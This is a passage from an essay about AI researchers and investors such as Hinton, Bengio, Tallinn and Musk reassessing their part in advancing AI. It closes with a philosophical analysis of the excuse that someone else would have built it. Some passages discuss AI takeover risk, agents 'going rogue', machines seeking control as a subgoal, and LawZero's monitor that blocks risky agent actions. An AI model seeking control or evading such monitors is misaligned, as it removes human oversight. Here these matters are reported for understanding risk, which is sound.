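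Huang's objection to the figure is fair, because no experiment or calculation produced it, but he is wrong about the predictions as a whole. Hinton noted that people had once dismissed as science fiction the idea of AI agents going rogue and learning to talk to each other, and said that "it's all happened". The bus comparison is a less convincing reply, because a person who refuses one bus gives up very little, while stopping AI would also mean losing whatever good it does. Hinton and Bengio's open letter that month asked for less than stopping AI. It called for a global body that would write rules for confining models capable of hacking and keep track of failures.

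In early November, Hinton said that humanity might have been better off never developing AI, and his reasons went beyond superintelligence. He feared "a huge gap between rich and poor" and the risk of "society being torn apart", TechRadar reported. He also expected an AI-powered attack to cause a disaster comparable to Chernobyl, such as a massive loss of electrical power, and hoped that it would make world leaders pay attention. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, quoted him as expecting it "either later this year or next year", which means by the end of 2027.

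Hinton told the same interviewer that he was not a "doomer", someone who thinks AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Later that month, he told Kennedy that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating people, but that they could still do a lot to prevent it.

### Bengio and Element AI

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, began his research career in 1986. His work on attention, a technique that lets a network weight parts of a text by their relevance to the part it is processing, helped lead to the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and similar models. He also co-founded Element AI, which opened in Montreal in 2016 to help other businesses use AI and played no part in the transformer's development. The company raised more than $250 million but struggled to turn its research into products that sold. The American software company ServiceNow agreed to buy it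 in November 2020, reportedly for about $230 million.

Bengio's statements show no sign that this disappointment soured him on AI. The sale came two years before ChatGPT, and in his account of changing his mind he writes about his research and does not mention the company.

Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an unusually detailed essay from August 2023, includes the arguments that had once reassured him. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the programs in his laboratory were so limited that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to gain a great deal from AI long before it became dangerous. Designing safety measures for human-level AI also seemed premature, since it would probably work differently from existing systems.

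The other arguments all depend on the first. If human-level AI is a century away, nobody knows what it will look like, and there will be plenty of time to enjoy the benefits. Once Bengio doubted that timeline, the other arguments had little support left.

Before *Human Compatible* came out in 2019, Bengio read and evaluated the book, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns about the danger of losing control of superhuman AI. Bengio writes that he understood Russell's arguments intellectually but did not absorb what they meant for his own career. He continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He now believes he was "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore the harmful uses of his research.

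Bengio's account goes further than Hinton's defense that he was not very aware of the risks. Bengio had read a book-length statement of them four years before he changed course. He attributes the delay partly to self-image, because people want to see themselves as good and find it painful to think that their work could be very destructive. But he is recalling his motives after a change of mind that made his earlier views look mistaken. In 2019, many people with no career at stake also thought that human-level AI was far off.

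### Bengio's reaction to ChatGPT

When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. The ones he found suggested to him that it was still far from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it used language. In March 2023, GPT-4 did better at reasoning too, probably without a fundamental change in design. OpenAI had apparently just used more computing power and more or better data. Bengio had argued in his papers that deliberate reasoning would need ingredients such systems lacked, so this progress counted against his view.

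He also had evidence that most people lacked. For more than two years, he had been working on a new way to train large networks that might supply the missing reasoning. If scaling alone had brought AI this far, and his method might provide some of what it still lacked, his estimate of decades to centuries was much too long.

After shortening his estimate, Bengio became alarmed for two further reasons. He accepted Hinton's argument about digital copies, which implied that machines built on the principles of human intelligence would soon surpass it. Then he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio explained that he was setting out the arguments partly because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". That wish is some evidence that he was not looking for reasons to be afraid,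 though it does not show that he was right.

The adjustment took him all winter and much of the spring, according to TIME. He compared it to believing you had acted well all your life and then being told you had been building a bomb. He also thought often about his grandson, who was 20 months old when he wrote the essay.

On 31 May 2023 the BBC published an interview with Bengio, with the headline claim that he felt "lost" over his life's work. In his essay he denied ever saying so, to the BBC or anyone else. He had said only, he wrote, that the situation was emotionally challenging for people inside the field. But Fortune, drawing on the BBC interview, quoted him as saying, "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going". Most likely he did use the word, about his state of mind at the time, and objected to a headline that applied it to his whole career. He also told the BBC that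 he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realized how fast AI would develop.

Bengio made a similar admission in an interview with Bloomberg Businessweek on 5 June 2026. "I think I should have been seeing ahead," he said, meaning that researchers were building something that could become extremely powerful and that they did not know how to control. Cooper (2026), in *AI Pioneer Admits*, presented this to investors as an admission that the field had crossed a threshold, but it added little to what Bengio had written about his own past in 2023. He was more specific about the obstacles, saying that AI companies, unlike the makers of nuclear weapons, have massive financial incentives to go faster, and that if one company develops safeguards, its competitors could reach similar capabilities within six to twelve months.

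### LawZero

Bengio changed his research as well as his opinions. In November 2023 he became chair of an international scientific report on AI safety. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes him as dividing his time between raising awareness of the risks and studying how to curb them. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit research organization with about $30 million in funding.

LawZero is trying to build "non-agentic" AI, which would answer questions and estimate the consequences of actions without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could check what another company's AI agent is about to do and block the action if the risk of harm seemed too high. If Hinton is right that dangerous subgoals arise from goals, an AI without goals should not develop them. The system would still have to be capable enough to understand the agents it was checking, and companies would have to agree to use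 it.

Hinton, by contrast, expects people to build superintelligent agents anyway and wants those agents to care about us. He and Bengio changed their minds in the same few months and for much the same reasons, but they now recommend nearly opposite kinds of machine.

### Yann LeCun

The evidence of 2022 and 2023 does not seem to have been enough on its own to cause alarm, because it did not alarm Yann LeCun, who knew how ChatGPT worked as well as Hinton and Bengio did. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with them for their work on neural networks, and he was chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company, when ChatGPT came out.

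In 2019 LeCun co-wrote an article in Scientific American arguing that people "dramatically overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover". He thought they confused intelligence with a desire to dominate because the two had gone together in human evolution. He wrote that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination "any more than horns do". He held the same position in 2023 and opposed any pause in research, though he supported regulating products. Smithsonian Magazine lists him as a signatory of the pause letter, but this must be a mistake, since he publicly rejected it.

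LeCun also thinks less of language models than Hinton does. He argues that a machine can't understand the physical world without causal reasoning and experience of it. Hinton told Zhao that learning from video and from handling objects would be far more efficient, but that a system can learn a surprising amount from text alone. For example, a language model that learns enough about the moves in a board game will in effect build a model of the board without ever seeing one. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that works on models of the physical world.

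Hinton and Bengio are alarmed because they believe that AI may soon surpass people and that people may then be unable to control it. ChatGPT was evidence mainly for the first belief. It showed that machines could do more than most researchers had expected, but it was a program that answered questions and had shown no tendency to seek control. LeCun could therefore be impressed by the progress and still reject the second belief for the reasons he had given in 2019.

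His comparison with horns is a good reply to the claim that a clever machine will automatically want power. It is a weaker reply to the argument that a machine would seek control as a subgoal, only because control is useful for some ordinary task. The experiments and breaches involving AI agents that Hinton cites are much more relevant to that argument than ChatGPT was, and they came later.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

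The founders of Mechanize are a harder test because they expected AI to transform the world and decided to help bring that about. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil worked at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress and forecasts where it will lead. In April 2025 they left to start Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practice office tasks. They said they aimed to fully automate the economy, which they expected to bring explosive growth and much higher standards of living.

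These three founded an AI company even though few people had studied the speed of AI progress more closely, which suggests that such knowledge alone doesn't make people regret building AI. They had rejected the usual arguments for extinction risk before they left, so the evidence of rapid progress made the benefits look closer without making the danger look worse. Some people concerned about AI safety reacted angrily, partly because Epoch had received money from donors who shared that concern.

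Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil had never accepted those arguments, so they had not changed sides. Jaime Sevilla, who co-founded Epoch and stayed there, had changed his mind, but in the opposite direction from Hinton and Bengio. He wrote that he had started the group to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. He was not very worried about a violent AI takeover, but he worried that AI could concentrate power or gradually reduce people's influence.

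People who agree on the odds can still disagree about what to do. In his essay, Bengio recalls a 1939 argument between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard over whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down. Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Bengio sides with Szilard on decisions about AI, as does Hinton in his bus example.

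Sevilla had a different idea of caution. He supported faster AI development partly because some of his relatives were old, and their health might depend on whether AI-driven growth arrived in ten years or in twenty. Bengio had less reason to hurry because he was thinking of his grandson, who was not yet two.

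## Companies that did not turn out as their founders and funders intended

Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk feared AI years before ChatGPT came out, so unlike Hinton and Bengio, they did not have to give up a reassuring belief about it. Both put money into AI companies because they thought the technology was dangerous and hoped to make it safer from the inside. Tallinn said in 2023 that his plan had failed, while Musk has complained mostly about what other people did with the company he funded.

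### Jaan Tallinn's plan

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and a founding engineer of Skype, was still working there when he discovered the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. In April 2026 he told Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold, that he had written software to put the essays in order. He met Yudkowsky in March 2009, and they talked for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco's airport. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), Tallinn had been a skeptic until then.

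Tallinn put more than $100 million of his Skype fortune into over 100 startups. He was an early backer of DeepMind and sat on its board. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". In a May 2024 interview with Hsu, he said he also invested to have a voice in a company. He was "always like a small investor" because he tried not to speed the companies up.

Tallinn can displace money from investors with no interest in safety only when a company has more willing investors than it needs and turns some of them away. Suppose a startup wants to raise $100 million, and such investors would supply all of it. If Tallinn puts in $40 million and the startup stops at $100 million, he displaces $40 million of their money. If the startup accepts everything on offer, it gets $140 million and can buy more computers. If the other investors would have supplied only $60 million, his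 money pays for work that would not have happened without him.

Staying small also limited what he could prevent. A seat on DeepMind's board had been valuable because the company was independent, and that independence ended when Google bought it. DeepMind's founders got Google to agree to an ethics board and spent years negotiating for more autonomy, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down.

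### Anthropic's first round

During the pandemic, Tallinn heard that Dario Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company and contacted him immediately. They had met through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million.

He told Semafor that he had been of two minds about the investment. It was great to have a lab focused on safety, but "this is proliferation", because another lab might add to the competition and speed up the whole field. He had therefore seen the main objection to his investment himself, and he can't say that the race surprised him.

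Leading the round is also hard to reconcile with being a small investor, because a lead investor usually negotiates the terms and commits a large sum, which reassures everyone else. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who shared Tallinn's worries about AI, so it is unclear how much money from careless investors Tallinn kept out.

Tallinn turned down a seat on Anthropic's board. He told Hsu it would have been a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded that campaigns on AI. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, to join instead. By 2026 Tallinn had little say. The board had grown until each stakeholder had "less and less voice", and he found it hard to follow events from out of town. He said of companies that did not want to act, "I don't think I can make them to do a thing."

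Anthropic also needed far more money than investors like Tallinn could supply. Each new generation of models took more computing power to train than the last, and the company raised the money for it from people and institutions with other priorities.

| Date | Source of money | Amount | Multiple of the 2021 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Round led by Tallinn | $124 million | 1 |
| 2022 | Round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX | $580 million | 4.7 |
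| By early 2023 | Google | $300 million | 2.4 |
| May 2026 | Private investors | $65 billion | 524 |
| November 2026 | Sale of shares to the public | More than $80 billion | More than 645 |

The figure for May 2026 comes from Forbes' *Fortunes Of Anthropic’s Seven Cofounders More Than Double To $16.6 Billion Each*. Two months before the public sale, The Irish Times' *Will Anthropic’s $2tn IPO make AI safer or more dangerous?* (2026) warned that investors' demands could conflict with the safety warnings from inside the industry. Even if every dollar of the first round had replaced one from a careless investor, it would hardly matter to a company raising this much money.

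### "Plan A failed"

Tallinn told Semafor in April 2023 that "Plan A failed." He was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded had not signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause. He saw a contradiction between "privately being concerned and then publicly trying to avoid any steps" to address the problem. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had a policy of not signing petitions.

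The missing signatures are weak evidence that the plan had failed. Tallinn told Hsu in 2026 that the organizers had chosen a six-month deadline partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without government intervention. If so, they can't have had much hope that the labs would stop voluntarily. He gave a better reason to think the plan had failed in the same 2023 interview, when he said AI was advancing so fast that even conscientious companies could no longer control it. He said he was "not sure if anyone should be" doing Anthropic's work.

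He did not say he wished he had kept his money. A year later he still described the strategy to Hsu in the present tense, and in 2025 he took part in a public exchange about whether his investment had made any difference. He seems to have concluded that investing in careful labs could not make AI safe, but he could believe that and still think it did some good.

His proposals have been fairly consistent since then. In 2023 he wanted governments to cap the computing power companies could use to train new models. In 2024 he called experiments with the most advanced models "completely reckless". By April 2026 he had largely given up on persuading the US administration directly and was trying to build public demand for rules.

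*Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that Tallinn went further in a BBC interview in December 2026. He said that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people did not keep AI under control. AI was helping to build more AI, he said, and "that process needs to stop", though people could go on using existing models during a moratorium. He had once hoped to restrain labs by owning part of them, but now he called it a step in the right direction that the Trump administration had stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

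Tallinn wanted a halt, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was discussing that week how to limit training. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that relied partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a raw model predicts text. Kaplan objected, and may well be right, that capping that measure alone would push labs toward reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches skills such as coding, and that this might be riskier.

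### Dustin Moskovitz

Moskovitz tried to buy influence over safety at two labs. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation he funded with his wife, Cari Tuna, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. The foundation said it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, not from the money. The foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019. Moskovitz fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). He then backed Anthropic and served as a board observer, a role that allowed him to attend meetings but not vote.

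When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, Moskovitz stood to make billions. He told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety". He had moved his support to Anthropic from a lab that disappointed him, and whose faults Anthropic was founded to remedy. But he became worried about Anthropic too, and had written on social media that the company, and AI in general, was advancing too quickly for society to control. He has not called his investment a mistake.

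### Elon Musk and OpenAI

Musk wanted to give Google a competitor. Berger (2023) reported in *Elon Musk has regrets about ChatGPT* that Musk had argued about AI with Google co-founder Larry Page, whom he found "quite cavalier" about the danger. Musk said OpenAI was meant to be the opposite of Google, a non-profit that shared its software openly, because the profit motive could be dangerous.

As a safety measure, openness stops one company from keeping a powerful technology to itself, but it also makes the technology available to anyone who wants to misuse it. Musk seems to have accepted this risk early on. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building very powerful AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

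The plan broke down over money and control. Musk told CNBC that he had once thought OpenAI had no hope of competing with DeepMind, like "an ant against an elephant". By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computers they needed, and they discussed forming a company that could sell shares. Musk asked to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, feared giving one person so much power over the technology. Musk then suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

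Much of this comes from emails that OpenAI published in 2024, when it was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit and could choose which ones to release. But they are Musk's own words, and they show that he had been willing to give up the non-profit structure if he could be in charge.

### The "huge idiot" remark

David Faber of CNBC asked Musk whether he should have had a larger stake in OpenAI after investing so much in it. "I fully admit to being a huge idiot here," Musk said. He had given OpenAI's charity roughly $50 million by his own estimate, or less than $45 million by OpenAI's, and had no shares. Headlines in May 2023 suggested that he regretted ChatGPT, but Berger's article shows that he was answering a question about money.

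In the same interview he insisted, "I am the reason OpenAI exists." He said he had thought of its name and recruited key scientists, including Sutskever. His desire for more of the credit suggests that he did not regret helping to create it.

Musk also objected on principle. He compared himself to a donor who funds an organization to save the Amazon rainforest and finds that it has become a lumber company. The comparison explains why a donor would feel cheated, but it conflicts with his answer to Faber, since a larger stake would have made him a part-owner of the business he objected to. The kindest reading is that he wanted the shares so that he could prevent the change.

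### The pause letter and xAI

Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023. Earlier that month he had incorporated a new AI company in Nevada, which he announced in July as xAI. The letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a company with no model yet would have lost very little by complying.

At the launch, Musk said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could but did not think that was realistic, so he would try to build a good version himself. A person can sincerely hold both views, but Musk had founded OpenAI on nearly the same reasoning and had just spent months telling interviewers how badly that had turned out.

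Musk registered his new company, xAI, as a benefit corporation, which commits a business to a public purpose as well as to profit. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up this safeguard by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He accused Altman and Brockman of persuading him to fund a charity and then turning it into a business that enriched them and OpenAI's partner, Microsoft. OpenAI replied that he had supported a profit-making structure himself and was now suing as a competitor. In February 2025, with the case still pending, he led a group of investors who offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, but the non-profit's board rejected the offer.

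At the trial in the spring of 2026, Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion, as Forbes reported. His testimony supports Musk's claim that people who had started a charity became very rich from the company that grew out of it, but it does not show that they had promised him they would not.

Musk lost his lawsuit, which Semafor later summed up as a family squabble within a new AI aristocracy. A donor can lose in court and still be right that a charity changed its purpose, because a court decides only whether the law gives the donor a remedy. OpenAI undoubtedly changed, but what Musk had asked for in 2017 and what he had done with xAI made it much harder for him to present himself as the defender of its original purpose.

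### Competition from other careful labs

Tallinn told Hsu that Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, once planned for DeepMind to build up a comfortable lead, stop at some point and use the time to make AI safer. A lab that does this can work on safety only until others catch up, which gives it up to two years if it is two years ahead but only two months if it is two months ahead.

OpenAI's arrival spoiled this plan, and Anthropic and xAI made matters worse. Researchers and ideas move between the labs, so none of them falls far behind. Musk helped start OpenAI because he distrusted Google. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI partly because they thought it was not focused enough on safety, and Sutskever later left to found another lab. All these founders had reasons to distrust the existing labs, but every new competitor reduced the time a careful leader could spend on safety without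 losing its lead.

According to Singh's *Anthropic* (2026), the company's founders kept Claude from the public because they were afraid of starting a race, but OpenAI started one anyway with ChatGPT. Tallinn had given Semafor a slightly different reason for the delay, that Anthropic wanted to deal with safety concerns first.

Friendly relations between the leaders have not stopped their companies from competing. Semafor noted reports that Hassabis had been an early investor in Anthropic and that Amodei considered him a role model. Tallinn says companies keep racing because one that slows down alone drops out of the race while the others carry on.

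### Eliezer Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky helped to inspire several of these labs, though he did not found, fund or work for any of them. He persuaded Tallinn, who went on to fund DeepMind and Anthropic. In 2010 he also introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, whose fund was one of the company's first investors. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

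That was Altman's judgment, and he had an obvious interest in teasing a critic. In his own best-known comment on the subject, Yudkowsky blames Musk, writing that the launch of OpenAI "trashed humanity's chances of survival" by destroying a spirit of cooperation among the few people then working on the problem. He has said in an interview that he did his crying in 2015, the year of the launch. He was grieving over what other people did, rather than admitting responsibility for it.

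Eliezer Yudkowsky's clearest reassessment of himself concerns his original plan for MIRI, which he founded in 2000 under a different name. He wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be good, but he soon gave up that assumption. In a 2008 essay on his "folly", he described realizing that his project could have destroyed the world if he had been able to carry it out. He never came close to doing so, so he had a mistaken belief to regret but no resulting damage.

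His later work went wrong in another way. He warned people about superintelligence to make them careful, but ambitious readers also concluded from his warnings that it was possible and enormously important, and some decided that they had better build it first.

### Connor Leahy

Connor Leahy changed his mind about openness more than once. In 2019, as a student in Munich, he tried to reproduce GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI was withholding from the public because it feared misuse. He announced that he would release his copy, but decided against it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He said that releasing it would weaken a useful habit of caution, even if this model was harmless.

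A year later he co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who built open versions of the models that followed. They argued that large companies would have such models anyway, and that independent researchers needed access to one to study the dangers. Many researchers did use EleutherAI's models, as the group had intended, but anyone else could use them too, including people with no interest in safety.

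In 2022 Leahy co-founded Conjecture, a London company that set out to make AI controllable. Like the larger labs, it depended on investors' money, though far less of it, and it tried to develop products to sell. By 2023 he was publicly calling for a halt to training ever larger models.

That is a change of strategy by a founder, but it does not show whether he regrets EleutherAI. EleutherAI's models were less capable than the best that companies had already built, so he could think the group did little harm and still oppose releasing today's strongest models.

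### Ed Newton-Rex

Ed Newton-Rex, a British composer, objected to how Stability AI obtained its training data. He had founded Jukedeck, which used AI to write music, and sold it to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2019. He later joined Stability, a company best known for generating images, as an employee and led its audio team. In September 2023 his team released a music generator trained on recordings that Stability had licensed. He hoped it would show that AI companies could pay for the data they used.

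Stability then told the US Copyright Office that training AI on copyrighted work without permission was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. Newton-Rex, who had shown that licensing was practical but could not make it company policy, resigned that November. He said such training could not be fair when the resulting models might compete with the people whose work they were trained on.

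He also said that he supported generative AI and had worked on it for 13 years. In January 2024 he founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies companies that get permission to use their training data. Neither his resignation nor his campaign implies that he regretted building Jukedeck.

### The influence on safety

Tallinn praised Anthropic even as he called his plan a failure. He told Semafor that it was "way more safety conscious than any of the labs that I've seen". The company had developed Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles, and it supported government oversight.

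In 2026 Anthropic held back the release of Mythos, its most capable model at the time. Tallinn told Hsu that this was the first serious counterexample to the view that companies will not regulate themselves, and he hoped it would relieve the pressure on other labs. But when Hsu asked whether he had helped cause the delay, Tallinn answered, "not directly". The episode is better evidence for starting a careful company than for investing in one to influence it, although the founders did need funding to start.

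Tallinn also thinks that concern about extinction now helps labs recruit. Talented researchers know that AI could get out of hand, he said, so they are reluctant to work for a leader who dismisses the danger. He cited the enormous sums Mark Zuckerberg has paid to attract staff to Meta as some evidence that such leaders have to pay more. If he is right, people who spread the warning gave lab leaders a reason to take it seriously, but also helped the most worried leaders hire the people who make AI more capable.

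Safety research has the same drawback. Tallinn told Hsu in 2024 that companies use almost every advance in safety to make their models more capable, because engineers who understand a model better can also improve it or run it more cheaply. In 2026 he guessed that the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on building and running AI and less than $1 billion on making it safe. He said he could be fairly sure of having an impact, but much less sure whether it would be positive.

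Some harsher critics within the AI safety community say that the community set out to make safety research advance faster than AI's capabilities and achieved the reverse. Defenders answer that capabilities were easier to improve, so the result does not prove that a better plan was available. They add that a leading lab run by people with no fear of AI would have done less safety research than Anthropic has. This is probably true, but it counts in the funders' favor only if such a lab would otherwise have taken Anthropic's place.

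## The argument that somebody else would have built it

When Hinton left Google in 2023, he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work if he had not. On that view, a builder makes no difference to the outcome. Anthropic's founders made a stronger claim, that a careful builder improves the outcome because careless ones would otherwise lead the field. Both claims depend on replaceability, or how likely it is that somebody else would have done the same thing at about the same time.

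Other people could have done much of Hinton's work. Several people worked out backpropagation independently, including the American researcher Paul Werbos in the 1970s and LeCun in the 1980s. In 2011, a year before Hinton and his students built their image-recognition network, a Swiss group won a contest for recognizing traffic signs with a similar kind of network. But for much of his career, Hinton kept working on neural networks and training students while most AI researchers did something else. Without him, other people would probably have made the same discoveries, but some of the discoveries would have come later, and his excuse doesn't account for that delay.

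### Measuring a builder's effect

A builder's effect is the difference between two worlds:

effect = outcome with the builder − outcome without the builder

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the builder, so any figure for the builder's effect is an estimate. It should include how much sooner the technology arrived because of the builder, any rivals the builder provoked into entering the field or spending more, and any safety work that nobody else would have paid for. A respected person who joins a project also signals approval of it, which may persuade others to work there or invest.

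Suppose a founder has a 10% chance of bringing a technology forward by 12 months, and a 90% chance of making no difference because somebody else would have produced it on the same date. The expected effect is 0.1 × 12, or 1.2 months. The founder can truthfully say that somebody else would probably have built it just as soon, even though the founder moved the expected date forward by more than a month. The actual effect is either a full year or nothing, and the founder may never find out which.

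Whether it is good or bad for a technology to arrive 1.2 months sooner depends on the technology. Sevilla, who hoped that AI would arrive in time to help his older relatives, would see the earlier arrival as a benefit, while Bengio would see it as time lost for making AI safe.

On Bengio's view, the founder's other effects can be added to the same sum. Suppose the company also provokes rivals, which reduces preparation time by another 0.6 months on average, and attracts researchers who would have stayed out of the field, which reduces it by 0.3 more. The total loss is then 2.1 months, and the founder has done more good than harm only if the company's safety research is worth more than that. These numbers are invented, but real founders have to make the same comparison, and the value of safety research is particularly hard to estimate.

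### When any one of ten companies is enough

The excuse is stronger when many people are ready to do the same thing. If ten companies could each build a dangerous technology on the same date and with the same results, no single company would change anything by staying out while the others went ahead. Yet if all ten stayed out, nobody would build it. Kagan (2011) describes the general problem, in which the results are bad if enough people do something, but it seems to make no difference what any one of them does.

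The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but correctly points out that somebody else would take the job. Glover worries that this would excuse almost anything, since somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer. He also thinks that anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find the excuse very hard to refute.

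Glover's answer depends on whether the harm comes all at once or by degrees. An election has what he calls an absolute threshold, because a candidate who wins by one vote wins completely. A power shortage has no such threshold. Someone who leaves a heater on may lengthen the blackout for everybody by a hundredth of a second, which nobody will notice, but the blackout gets longer as more people do it. Glover argues that such harms are divisible, so if a hundred acts together cause one noticeable harm, each act has caused a hundredth of it.

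He defends this principle with a story that Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells. A hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred plates instead of taking a whole plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but every bandit can claim to have done no harm because nobody notices the loss of a single bean.

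The ten companies are like the voters rather than the bandits, because one company is enough to produce the whole result. On Glover's view, a company that would change nothing by staying out has not caused a tenth of the harm. But real AI development is more like the power shortage, because each lab trains researchers, publishes results and buys chips, which probably brings powerful AI a little closer. A founder who uses the ten-company excuse has to show that their company had no effect on when powerful AI arrives.

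Even when the main result would be the same whoever took the job, Glover thinks side effects often count against taking it. The scientist could do something useful instead, and a refusal on principle might make weapons research slightly less respectable. Refusing would also leave the scientist free to campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover adds that such effects can reinforce themselves, as when votes for a small party persuade more people that it can win. AI companies may multiply in the same way, with each new lab making the next one easier to justify.

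These side effects are larger for famous people. Glover mentions the philosopher Bertrand Russell as someone whose refusal might have mattered a great deal. Hinton's refusal might have too. Glover accepts that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

People often answer this excuse by asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Glover doubts that this helps. A full description of the scientist's act includes the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job, and if everybody in exactly that position accepted, the outcome would be no worse. Ignoring what others will do can change the answer, but it can also be disastrous. For example, a country that disarms because every country should may find that it is the only one to do so.

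Another objection is about fairness. Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) suggest that failing to do your part can be unfair even when it burdens nobody. This would count against a company that entered while its rivals were holding back, but much less against one whose rivals were all already going ahead, because it would not be taking advantage of anyone's restraint.

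### Derek Parfit's change of mind

Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, would not give each of the ten companies a tenth of the blame either. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), he rejected dividing a total harm among the people who took part. He thought we should ask what difference each act makes, but added that an act can also be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. If two men shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed, neither shot makes a difference, but together they kill. On this view, all ten companies could be acting wrongly.

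Four years later Parfit withdrew the addition. "I now believe that the mistake was mine," he wrote in a rough draft called *What We Together Do* (1988). He had come to think that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. He compared people in such cases to walkers in a flat valley who can reach higher ground only by moving together. A group can therefore produce a worse outcome than it could have without any member deserving blame.

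For practical decisions, Parfit recommended multiplying each possible effect of an act by its probability and adding up the results. An act with a 50% chance of saving twenty lives and a 20% chance of killing five people has an expected value of 10 − 1, or nine lives saved. This method changes the case of the ten companies, because a real founder can't be certain that any of the other nine will go ahead. If each decides independently and has a probability *p* of going ahead, the chance that none does is (1 − *p*)⁹.

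| Chance that each of the other nine goes ahead | Chance that none of them does |
|---|---|
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | One in a billion |

Even a 0.2% chance that nobody else builds the technology can matter when the stakes are high. If the technology would kill a million people and nine other founders each have a 50% chance of going ahead, a founder who stays out saves about 2,000 lives on average.

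The companies are also unlikely to decide independently. A new law or a loss of investor interest would affect all of them, so they would tend to go ahead or hold back together. If the other nine always made the same choice, the chance that none of them went ahead would be 50% instead of 0.2%. Founders who say somebody else would certainly have built the technology often assume that nothing could have stopped the whole group.

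### Anthropic's founding argument

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' values and behavior, describes the company's decision to build a technology it considers dangerous as "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Amodei (2026) makes the same comparison in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying the founders believed they could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

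Anthropic's bet pays off only if other companies would have built powerful AI anyway and would have been less careful. If the first condition is false, Anthropic has added to the danger, and if the second is false, it has not reduced it. Both could hold, since many people want to build AI and fewer would give up much for safety. But a company important enough to change how the industry behaves is probably also important enough to speed it up. Amodei accepts this, writing that Anthropic has more influence on other companies when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

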